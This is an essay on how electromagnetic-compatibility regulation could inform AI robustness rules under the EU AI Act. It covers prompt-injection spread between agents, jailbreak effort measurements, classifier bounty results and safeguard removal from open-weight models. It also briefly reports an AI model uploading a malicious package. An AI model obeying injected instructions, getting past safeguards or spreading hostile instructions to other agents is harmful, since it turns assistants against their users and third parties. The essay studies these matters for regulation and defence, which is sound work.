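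Keeping the test secret does little against an attacker who has the product. It would be more useful to tell the laboratory's attacker how the defence works and allow time to adapt to it. The laboratory would still have to repeat the test as attackers improve, and EMC committees do not work at that pace. The second edition of IEC 61000-4-36 came six years after the first, whereas a single Anthropic system card covers two generations of attack program.

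### Strength and distance

A stronger electromagnetic attack is harder to mount. Jiang and colleagues rate shielding as weak protection because an attacker can overcome a 40 dB shield by transmitting 10,000 times as much power. That is a fair criticism, but more power generally requires larger, more expensive and more conspicuous equipment, and doubling the attacker's distance further quadruples the power needed. By contrast, a hostile email costs almost nothing to send and is just as effective from another continent.

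Even for radio fields, strength is an incomplete measure, because equipment has passed at 100 V/m and failed at 10 mV/m. The IEC responded by grouping attackers by capability. This is close to specifying an attack budget, and a regulator could do the same for AI.

However, the regulator cannot calculate the immunity a product needs from the strength of an attack and the protection around it. With electromagnetic noise, an engineer who knows how much a wall weakens fields at a given frequency can subtract that figure for any transmitter on that frequency. A filter for hostile text has no such fixed value. It may stop four out of five attempts by one attack program and far fewer by another, so the laboratory has to test each combination of defence and attacker. The regulator can use the results to rank attackers.

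### One failure in every copy

A power surge that resets one refrigerator may leave the one next door running, because the surge weakens along the wiring and no two units are exactly alike. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a message that works against one user's assistant may work against every other assistant that runs the same model.

Suppose a million people use an assistant and each has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, about 10,000 people will suffer one, almost certainly between 9,700 and 10,300. If the breaches all depend on whether someone discovers one message that works everywhere, there is a 99% chance of no breaches and a 1% chance of a million. The average is 10,000 in both cases, so a certificate that gives only an average failure rate doesn't show which case applies.

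Electromagnetic attacks lie somewhere in between. The keyboard experiment suggests that nearly all products in a class can share a weakness, but the attacker still has to get close to each keyboard.

Testing cannot fix this, but a laboratory can measure it by trying each successful message against many users' set-ups. Some of the safety engineers' remedies also become less useful, although limits on an agent's permissions do not. Duplicate channels help only if they fail independently, and two copies of one model that check each other's work may both follow the same message.

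One advantage of identical copies is that a repair can reach all of them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it for every user within a day or so, while a refrigerator maker has to recall its products or send out technicians. A regulator could therefore set a deadline for repairs after someone reports a working attack. The deadline would achieve less for models that people have downloaded, because the developer cannot change those copies.

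### Agents as one another's environment

The comparison with EMC is strongest for AI agents that read what other agents write. A purchasing agent may read quotations drafted by suppliers' agents, and an email assistant may summarise messages written by other people's assistants. One product's output then acts as a disturbance to another, as it does among electrical appliances in a kitchen. If outputs were limited, the agents reading them could need less immunity. Annex III of the 1989 Directive made the same link for electrical equipment.

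A simple model of epidemics shows how this could work. Suppose that a hostile instruction has taken over one agent, which writes to m other agents. A share q of its messages pass the instruction on, and a share p of the agents that receive it obey. On average, each agent that obeys takes over

R = m × q × p

others. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R) agents, including the one that started it. If R is above 1, it can go on growing until few agents are left to take over.

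In this model, q measures emission and p measures lack of immunity. If each agent writes to 20 others and always passes the instruction on (q = 1), p has to stay below 5% to keep R below 1. If an output limit cuts q to 0.1, p only has to stay below 50%. A standards committee could therefore combine a stricter emission limit with a looser immunity requirement, or the reverse, much as committees do for distortion on the mains.

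A laboratory could test an agent's output by putting a harmless instruction into the material the agent reads and counting how often the instruction appears in the agent's messages to others. The test would have to allow for honest quotation, since an assistant asked to forward an email has to forward all of it. The limit might then apply only to instructions that the agent passes on without marking them as someone else's words.

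Even a strict limit on each product would not guarantee that the products are safe in combination. The European Commission warns that a system may fail the requirements although each product in it carries the CE mark, the manufacturer's sign of conformity. It gives programmable controllers combined with motor drives as an example. For agents, m depends on the network, so an agent that is safe when it writes to five others may be unsafe when it writes to fifty.

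All these values are invented, and a regulator would have to measure them on real products. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded shows that one AI system's output can reach strangers' computers quickly. But people and programs routinely install packages from that repository, so the incident is weak evidence of how often one agent would obey another's text.

### A hostile agent outside the rules

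Now suppose that an attacker who has made no declaration of conformity sends a hostile instruction directly to 10,000 agents, each of which writes to 15 others. The table compares an output limit with an improvement in immunity.

| Measure | q | p | Obey the attacker directly | R | Total taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% | 500 | 0.75 | 2,000 |
| Output limit | 0.1 | 5% | 500 | 0.075 | 541 |
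| Better immunity | 1 | 2.5% | 250 | 0.375 | 400 |

Halving p helps more here than cutting q to a tenth, because it reduces both the direct effect and the later spread. No output limit can bring the total below 500, because the attacker does not obey it.

EMC has the same weakness with jammers, but a jammer has to be within radio range of its victims, where the authorities can look for it. A hostile agent can run on a downloaded model in a country that has no such rules.

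Balancing emission against immunity might still work in a closed network, such as a marketplace that admits only certified agents. Such a network would resemble the protected mains supplies that laboratories use for sensitive instruments. The operator would have to keep out hostile documents as well as hostile agents, which is difficult if the agents read quotations, invoices or web pages from outside the network.

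The model also assumes that agents obey or refuse independently. If they all run the same AI model, a message that takes over one may take over nearly all, which would put p close to 1. R is then 15 without an output limit and 1.5 with q at 0.1, so the instruction spreads in both cases. It dies out only if q is below one-fifteenth, or about 7%. A strict output limit is therefore a useful second barrier if immunity fails everywhere at once. On an open network, a committee could not lower the immunity level in exchange for a strict output limit, because the immunity level has to match what outsiders send.

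## Misuse by the system's own user

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the people harmed are usually elsewhere, whereas a hostile email makes an assistant act against its own user. The EMC Directive makes little provision for users who attack, because it is based on the assumption that people buy equipment to use it normally.

### Used as intended

Article 3 of the 1989 Directive allows apparatus onto the market only if it complies with the Directive's requirements "when it is properly installed and maintained" and used for its intended purposes. This condition also limits the manufacturer's responsibility. If the owner of a drill removes the parts that suppress its sparks, the neighbours' radios will buzz, but the manufacturer has not broken the Directive.

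A jammer violates the Directive when its owner uses it as intended, so the authorities can keep it off the market without testing its immunity to interference.

A general-purpose AI model resembles neither product very closely. People use it for homework, letters and programming, so a ban would deprive them of far more than a ban on jammers does. But a user can also use it to do harm just by typing, without tools or any change to the model.

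### Harmful output under attack

EMC laboratories test emission and immunity separately. If AI systems were tested this way, both tests could miss a jailbreak. An emission test that used ordinary requests would include no hostile input. An immunity test checks whether the product keeps doing its job, and a jailbroken chatbot still answers fluently and does what its user wants. The chatbot would pass under criterion A unless its specification counted refusal as part of the job.

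| | Acceptable output | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary input** | The system does the task | An agent deletes a stranger's records while tidying its user's files |
| **Hostile input** | The system refuses, or its answer is no use to the attacker | A user obtains working help with a crime |

A limit on misuse would cap the share of hostile inputs that lead to harmful output. Hostile inputs here include plain requests for something harmful, even if they contain no trick. The test would also need to include ordinary requests, to catch a system that refuses everything.

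OpenAI measured something close to this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it released in 2026. It used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, and then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after further repairs it solved none. The last figure applies only to that jailbreak, but the method is sound because it measures what the attacker gains, regardless of which safeguard fails.

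How much the attacker gains also depends on what they could get without the system. Anthropic proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks in 2026 and illustrated it with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been rated severe, but the same jailbreak today rates zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A limit on harmful output would therefore need regular revision even if the model never changed.

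### How long an expert needs

One common measure of misuse safeguards is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes the Institute's tests on two leading systems released six months apart. For the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked answers about biological misuse. For the later one, this took over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The Institute does not name the systems, and the difference may be due to different developers as much as different generations.

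The Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and protection varied by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the Institute's researchers, reports that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the Institute thinks the developer's effort matters most.

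In 2026 the Institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds. OpenAI reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. The testers had help that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy and the reasoning of the AI model that monitors conversations. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the testers reported, but the Institute expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

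*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, measures attack effort in dollars instead of hours. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four models and estimated what an attacker with its tools would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

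The two results for GPT-5.6 look inconsistent because they involve different kinds of attacker. Ten hours of expert work at $200 an hour would cost $2,000, far less than $14,000. But FAR.AI priced an automated search that recombines known techniques, while the Institute used skilled people with inside information. Hours, dollars and the number of attempts all mean little without a description of the attacker.

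Both measures also describe the effort of finding a jailbreak, which may be much greater than the effort of using one. Once somebody has published it, the next user may need only minutes. Anthropic's draft scale partly deals with this by using separate scores for how easily an attacker can obtain a jailbreak and how much work it takes to use.

### A test of classifiers

Many developers add classifiers, separate AI programs that monitor a conversation and block dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version increased refusals by only 0.38%.

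*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of later versions. Testers in a bounty programme tried to get answers to eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk finding if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

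The oldest design in the tests applied one classifier to the user's input and another to the output alone. Its replacement checked the output together with the input. The production version also checks both, but it starts with a check that uses very little compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
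|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output judged alone | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Output judged with input | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Judging input and output together makes sense because the same answer can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another. But the counts are too small to prove that it works better. If the first two designs were equally robust, the newer one would still have two or fewer of the fifteen findings about a quarter of the time by chance. The production version's single finding is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.024 per thousand, which is higher than the rate measured for the oldest design. These calculations treat attempts as independent, so the evidence is even weaker when testers learn from their failures.

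Testers attacked the production version for about 1,736 hours, and the only one who succeeded needed 30 hours. A certificate should give both figures, because the 30 hours leave out everyone who failed. No tester got all eight answers with half the detail an unprotected model would give. That was also true of an earlier two-stage version in the bounty programme, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and considerable effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

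The refusal rates were measured on real traffic, which for the production version dates from December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues contrast that version's rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the 0.38% reported in the earlier research. But the oldest design in their own comparison refused only 0.073% of requests, so the new design explains little of the drop.

An average over all traffic also understates the burden on specialists, since most people never ask about pathogens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a biology-only test by the outside evaluator SecureBio. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused 4.7% of the benign ones, up from 1%. For every 1,000 requests of each kind, the new safeguards stopped 167 more harmful ones and 37 more benign ones. Whether that is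 a good trade depends on how many requests of each kind people send and how much harm the extra answers would have done.

The model's training also protects against misuse. OpenAI tested three generations of its models on a fixed set of attacks, without outside filters, and counted how often each one refused to give unsafe help.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
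| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The older models look worse here than they would in ordinary use, because OpenAI's attack programs generated these prompts to defeat GPT models. Half the prompts came from a program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the improvement is probably not just memorisation. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol also suggest that the filters around the model contributed a lot to its good result on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

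### Foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

The AI Act requires more of a manufacturer than the EMC Directive does. Providers of high-risk systems must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

The concept comes from product safety law, where it typically covers carelessness. A busy doctor, for example, may accept a diagnostic program's suggestion without checking it, or use the program on patients it was not designed for. The provider has to reduce such risks through design and safeguards, take them into account when planning human oversight, and describe in the instructions any foreseeable misuse that could be dangerous. A recital states that addressing foreseeable misuse should not require extra training of the system,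 but encourages providers to consider such training.

The definition does not exclude malicious use, and a developer that pays people to attempt jailbreaks can hardly claim that jailbreaks are unforeseeable, though a particular new one may be. The most sensible reading is probably that a provider must expect attempts and defend against the known kinds. Instructions are a poor remedy for deliberate misuse, because a warning that may help the doctor will not stop someone who wants to do harm, and may show them where to start.

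The duty also covers only high-risk systems. A general chatbot may fall outside that category, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

### Who should prevent misuse

One view is that the criminal law and deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, should deal with misuse. The user chose to do harm, and people do not normally hold a drill maker responsible for a burglary. Deployers also know things that a developer does not. A security company testing a client's network does much the same work as a criminal breaking into it. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and neither is obvious from the text of a request.

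A developer that cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones has to block both. Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless requests that come close to dangerous ones, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Such blocking can severely limit what honest users can do. In OpenAI's tests of defensive security work, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required demonstrating that a flaw was exploitable, compared with 92% under the settings for vetted defenders.

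The opposing view is that the developer can prevent misuse most efficiently. One repair to a hosted model protects every user at once, whereas the police have to find offenders one by one, often abroad and after the damage is done. The defences need not require much computation either. Cunningham and colleagues cut the extra computation their classifiers need to 3.5% of what the oldest design needed. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences exist, and that other developers already use them. It adds that an attacker refused by one model can try another. A careful developer therefore protects the public less than its own test results suggest, which is a reason for a legal minimum that applies to all developers.

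The case for making the developer responsible for preventing misuse is stronger where harm would be severe and honest uses are few. The UK AI Security Institute notes that such subjects may be easier to defend without losing beneficial uses, and prosecuting someone for starting an epidemic does not undo it. Many people need security testing for honest purposes, but the developer can offer a restricted service to the public and a fuller one to customers with a verified identity and purpose. The deployer is then responsible for how its staff use the service. Petty fraud committed with a chatbot's help is probably best left to the criminal law, since the requests look like requests for ordinary business letters.

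A certificate could follow the same division. It would state how often the system produced harmful output under attack on a few subjects where the harm could be severe, and identify the service the laboratory tested. The result for the public version of GPT-6 Astra, for instance, would be weak evidence about the version for vetted defenders.

### Models that anyone can download

All of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the learned parameters and run the model on their own computer. The user can switch off the filters and, according to the Institute, cheaply remove the trained refusals. The developer cannot ban the user. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

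Stripping the safeguards from a model is partly comparable to removing the suppression parts from a drill. An EMC certificate covers the drill as sold. An owner who alters it creates one electrically noisy drill, but a person who strips a model's safeguards can publish the altered file for everyone.

A certificate for an open-weight model could still describe how the unaltered model behaves with ordinary input, which is useful to a company that wants to build a product on it. A company that hosts the model behind its own filters could have that service tested for resistance to misuse, but the certificate would apply to the service rather than the model.

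To certify the model file itself against misuse, a laboratory would first have to remove the safeguards. It would retrain the model within stated limits on time, data and computing power, then measure how much more the model helped with harmful tasks than freely available tools do. A model could pass only if it lacked the dangerous knowledge and an attacker could not restore that knowledge within the same limits.

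Developers can try to achieve this by leaving harmful material out of the training data. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this filtering was effective and selective in open-weight models that work with proteins, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. A certificate would therefore depend heavily on the retraining budget, and could become obsolete within a few years as computing gets cheaper.

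Open models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards matter. In July 2026 the Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, keeping attackers out of the best closed model delays their access to a given skill by roughly half a year, which defenders can use to repair software.

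If an open model fails the test with its safeguards removed, adding filters will not help. The regulator then has to decide, as with a jammer, whether anyone may distribute the model at all. It has to do so before publication, because it cannot recall copies afterwards.

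## Self-declared conformity in the EMC Directive and the AI Act

Jammers are among the few products for which authorities must decide before sale whether anyone may distribute them. Manufacturers of most electrical equipment can start selling after making a self-declaration, a signed statement on their sole responsibility that the product meets the law. No official or outside laboratory examines the product first. The AI Act will let providers of most high-risk AI systems do the same, although they have far fewer standards to rely on.

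### From assessment to CE mark

The 2014 Directive calls this procedure Module A, or internal production control. Suppose a company plans to sell a refrigerator with an electronic control board.

The company's engineers begin with an EMC assessment, in which they work out which disturbances matter, such as static discharge from a hand on the control panel, bursts from other appliances and noise from the refrigerator's own compressor switching. They have to consider all normal operating conditions, including cooling and defrosting. If the company sells the model both with and without an ice maker, they also have to confirm that every configuration it considers representative of intended use meets the requirements.

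Most companies then apply harmonised standards, in this case mainly the European versions of CISPR's standards for household appliances, and test against their limits. A company may also use its own methods. Module A does not specify who carries out the tests, so the company can use its own laboratory or pay another.

The company compiles technical documentation from which someone else could judge whether the refrigerator complies. The documentation includes a description, design drawings with explanations, a risk analysis, calculations, test reports and a list of the harmonised standards the company applied. If the company applied only parts of a standard, it has to specify which parts, and if it did not apply a standard, it has to describe its own solution.

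During production, the company makes sure that later units match the documented design. It puts the CE mark on every refrigerator, signs one declaration for the model, and keeps the declaration and the documentation for ten years after the last units go on the market. The company has to send these papers to the authorities only if they ask for them during that time.

The Commission's evaluation of the Directive puts the cost of testing at about €15,000. A manufacturer may also pay €5,000 to €20,000 for assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state. Testing costs 30 cents per unit for a firm that sells 50,000 refrigerators and €75 per unit for one that sells 200 laboratory instruments. A notified body would add €25 to €100 to the cost of each instrument. Compulsory outside assessment would therefore be hardest on small producers.

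### The rule of 1989

The original Directive was stricter. Its Article 10(1) let a manufacturer declare conformity without outside help only if it had applied national versions of the harmonised standards or, where none existed, national standards that the Commission had accepted.

Article 10(2) covered products whose manufacturers had applied the standards only in part or not at all, and products for which no standard existed. The manufacturer had to keep a technical construction file describing the product and the steps taken to make it comply. The file had to include a report or certificate from a competent body, an organisation that met the Directive's criteria for skill and independence. The manufacturer still signed the declaration, so it remained responsible for the product.

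Makers of radio transmitters and of telecommunications terminals, such as telephones, also needed a type-examination certificate before they could sign the declaration of conformity. In this certificate, a notified body certified that the type of equipment complied. The Council exempted transmitters intended exclusively for radio amateurs.

Under Article 10(1) of the original EMC Directive, a manufacturer that applied the standards in full, such as a refrigerator maker, could declare conformity by itself. This contradicts the Commission's evaluation, which states that manufacturers could not assess their own products before the 2004 Directive. Europe therefore has roughly a decade more experience of self-declaration than the evaluation implies.

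An immunity standard specifies how strong a field to apply and what counts as a failure, so an authority can repeat the manufacturer's test and compare results. Without a standard, whether immunity is "adequate" is largely a matter of opinion, so it made sense for the Council's 1989 rule to require an assessment from someone other than the seller.

Directive 2004/108/EC made the use of a notified body voluntary. Since then, a manufacturer that departs from the standards has been able to assess its own product if it documents how the product meets the requirements. By 2004 the committees had written standards for many common products, so probably only a minority of manufacturers still needed an outside opinion.

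### Article 15 and its gaps

Article 15 of the AI Act, the closest equivalent to the immunity duty, requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which providers may achieve through backups and fail-safe plans. The system must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against manipulated training data, manipulated components from other models, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

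The phrase "third parties" fits a stranger who sends a hostile email better than a user who jailbreaks the system. The Act's separate duty to consider foreseeable misuse is probably a firmer basis for requiring protection against jailbreaks.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity to which the provider has tested the system. A company selling software that ranks job applicants will therefore have to give its customers something like the immunity statement sketched earlier for an email assistant. The Act does not prescribe a unit, an attack budget or a format for this statement, so two sellers could comply with statements that customers could not compare.

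Nolte and colleagues found several gaps in these provisions. The Act does not define robustness or what it means for a system to perform "consistently" throughout its life. Article 15 applies to whole AI systems, while most research on robustness concerns models, and a good result for a model does not show that the system containing it complies. The Act also requires cybersecurity, but not robustness, from the most capable general-purpose models. They hope that standards and official guidelines will close such gaps.

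The provision on measurement also has a gap. It names accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but not cybersecurity, which most lacks an agreed measure.

### Who signs for an AI system

Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift, or because it serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III. These purposes fall within biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, justice, and elections. An email assistant normally belongs to neither group, so Article 15 does not apply to it.

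Article 43 of the AI Act prescribes internal control for every use listed in Annex III except biometrics. The provider checks its quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act. It then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and keeps the documentation for ten years. The procedure is close to the EMC Directive's Module A, with quality management added. No notified body takes part, even if no harmonised standard exists.

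Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces or infer their emotions, are subject to a rule much like the one in the 1989 directive. The provider may use internal control if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the quality management system and the documentation. If the police or migration authorities will use the system, a public authority acts as the notified body.

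| Product or system | Standards applied in full | Standards missing or applied in part |
|---|---|---|
| Most apparatus, 1989 Directive | Self-declaration | Competent body's report or certificate, then declaration |
| Telecom terminals and radio transmitters, 1989 Directive | Type-examination, then declaration | Type-examination, then declaration |
| Apparatus under the EMC Directives since 2004 | Self-declaration | Self-declaration |
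| Biometric systems, AI Act | Self-declaration or notified body | Notified body |
| Other purposes in Annex III, AI Act | Self-declaration | Self-declaration |

AI inside a regulated product follows the procedure for that product. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, clarifies that a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. The Omnibus also clarifies that if a product needs outside assessment solely because of electromagnetic interference that does not affect health and safety, this does not make the AI in it high-risk.

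For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the AI Act has adopted the EMC Directive's 2004 rule on self-declared conformity without the fifteen years of standards work that preceded that rule.

An AI provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This rule suits a refrigerator, whose immunity does not fall when someone builds a better spark generator, but an AI system can become much easier to attack without any change to it, because attackers improve. The provider has to monitor its product after sale and correct it if it no longer complies, but a stronger attack program does not in itself trigger a new assessment.

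### Dates as of December 2026

The high-risk rules are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in the Omnibus, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules outside the high-risk requirements |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on certain sexual images |
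| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for purposes in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. But they cannot yet enforce Article 15. When they can, they will have no compulsory outside assessment to check, except for biometrics and AI in products.

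Systems that are already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. If one unit is on the market by then, the exemption covers its whole type and model. A provider that sells its first copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 could go on selling the unchanged program for years without meeting Article 15. Providers that often update their systems will lose the exemption sooner. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

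The new bans cover systems built to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They also cover general systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A recital explains that adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce such output, taking account of foreseeable ways to get around them.

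This is the closest the Act comes to a limit on harmful output under attack, and it applies to image generators that are not high-risk. But the Act does not define "sufficiently" by a rate, and no notified body checks the safeguards before release. A provider has to judge for itself whether one prohibited image in 10,000 attempts is few enough, and will learn only after release whether an authority agrees.

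### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider has to evaluate the model by current methods, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The evaluation must include conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The provider also has to ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Council used much the same wording for immunity in 1989.

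The AI Act provides no CE mark, declaration of conformity or notified body for such models. The cybersecurity duty is partly about theft, and a recital also mentions leaks, unauthorised releases and the circumvention of safety measures, which includes jailbreaks.

Article 55 applies to the model's provider, so it does not require a company that builds an email assistant on the model to test the assistant. If a prompt injection makes the assistant forward private files, neither Article 15 nor Article 55 clearly covers the failure. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, may cover it.

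Model providers also lack a standard to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The Commission instead points providers to a voluntary code of practice. Providers can show compliance by following the code, but only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. Under the code, providers should use independent outside evaluators unless their model is similar to ones already known to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

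### The draft standard on cybersecurity

CENELEC, the committee responsible for the EMC standards, is writing the standards for high-risk AI with CEN, the European committee for most other subjects. The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The committees missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The European Parliament reports that by late October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

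A published standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and only for the requirements it covers. The quality management standard covers Article 17, so even after the Commission cites it, following it will give a provider no presumption that its system resists faults or attacks. Those requirements are in Article 15, for which no standard had yet been finished.

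CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), dated May, is the draft for the cybersecurity part of Article 15. A separate draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. This division matches Nolte and colleagues' reading of the law, with attacks covered in the cybersecurity draft and accidents in the robustness draft.

Under prEN 18282, the provider first describes where and how the system will operate. The provider then identifies weaknesses and threats, decides which risks are relevant and acceptable, selects measures, tests them and documents the results. The draft's definitions include prompt injection, whether the attacker enters instructions directly or places them in material the system reads. However, the draft has about a page on threats specific to generative AI and roughly twice as much on poisoned training data alone.

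Under the testing chapter's section on adversarial testing, the provider identifies the relevant attacks, designs and runs the tests, and states what it assumes the attacker knows. The results would mean little without that last step. The chapter also covers red-team testing, in which people or programs imitate attackers, and the events in a system's life that call for new tests. If better attack methods count as such an event, the standard could make up for the Act's narrow trigger for a new assessment.

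There are strong signs that the draft leaves the pass mark to the provider. Its section on acceptance criteria shares one page with three others, which leaves little room for levels suited to different systems and attackers. The section on adversarial testing takes up at most two pages. The draft also has no normative references, so it relies on no other standard for a test method. The IEC's immunity standard for homes, by contrast, relies on a separate document for each test and sets the level to apply.

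CEN-CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. These could be rules of procedure, such as requiring the provider to set a maximum attack success rate before testing and justify it. Such a rule would usefully stop a provider from choosing the threshold after seeing the result, but it would not make different companies' declarations comparable.

The introduction also lets providers use other measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if they justify those measures in their documentation. The draft offers no "guarantees against all possible attacks".

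A standards committee has reasons not to set a numerical pass mark. The same standard has to cover face recognition, credit scoring and exam marking, and a single success rate would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. Attack methods also change faster than committees can revise a standard. However, the committee could define a few attack budgets and require providers to report their results at each. Later standards for particular uses could then set the pass marks.

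When the committee sent the draft out for comment on 7 May 2026, CEN-CENELEC listed 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. That would leave providers less than eleven months before the requirements for Annex III apply, and the Commission still has to cite the standard during that time.

### Self-declaration or an outside audit

Self-declaration is quick and cheap, and it keeps responsibility with the company that knows the product best. An outside certificate can weaken that responsibility if the seller treats it as an excuse. An authority can also check the declaration by buying the refrigerator and applying the same 4-kilovolt discharge, so self-declaration does not depend on trust alone.

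That check needs a fixed test, because if a provider chooses its own attacker, its declaration of an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity is hard to refute. The result can depend heavily on the attacker. The earlier version of Gray Swan's attack program rarely succeeded against Claude Opus 5, while the stronger version nearly always did.

An outside auditor has less reason to choose a weak attacker, but may lack the skill or computing power to mount a strong attack. At an assumed €2 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol would have cost at least €1.4 million, over ninety times the typical cost of testing a product for EMC. Few auditors could pay for such a search themselves. It would be more realistic for them to choose the scenarios, watch the developer run its attack program, and have skilled people carry out a smaller test on the auditor's behalf. The UK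 AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, which suggests that this smaller test would be worth paying for.

Auditors also have an interest in pleasing the client who pays them. The 1989 Directive required staff at the outside bodies to be independent of everyone with an interest in the product, but manufacturers could still switch to a more lenient body. The AI Act has the same weakness where biometric providers choose their own notified body. The European Parliament and Council found a better arrangement for systems that the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, supervises directly. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the fee, but the Commission appoints the notified body and can dismiss it for poor work.

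The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that an Illinois law signed in July is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. The audits start in 2028. European law will not require any outside examination of the same developers' general-purpose models then, although developers that follow the voluntary code may arrange one.

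The Illinois rule applies to the developer regardless of how customers use the model, so it covers companies that fall outside the EU's list of high-risk purposes. An annual audit also gives outsiders a regular chance to consider new attack methods, though a year is a long time when developers may replace a model within months. If auditors mainly check whether a developer has followed its own safety policy, a company with a weak policy could pass. Such an audit would tell the buyer of an email assistant little about how many hostile messages the assistant withstands.

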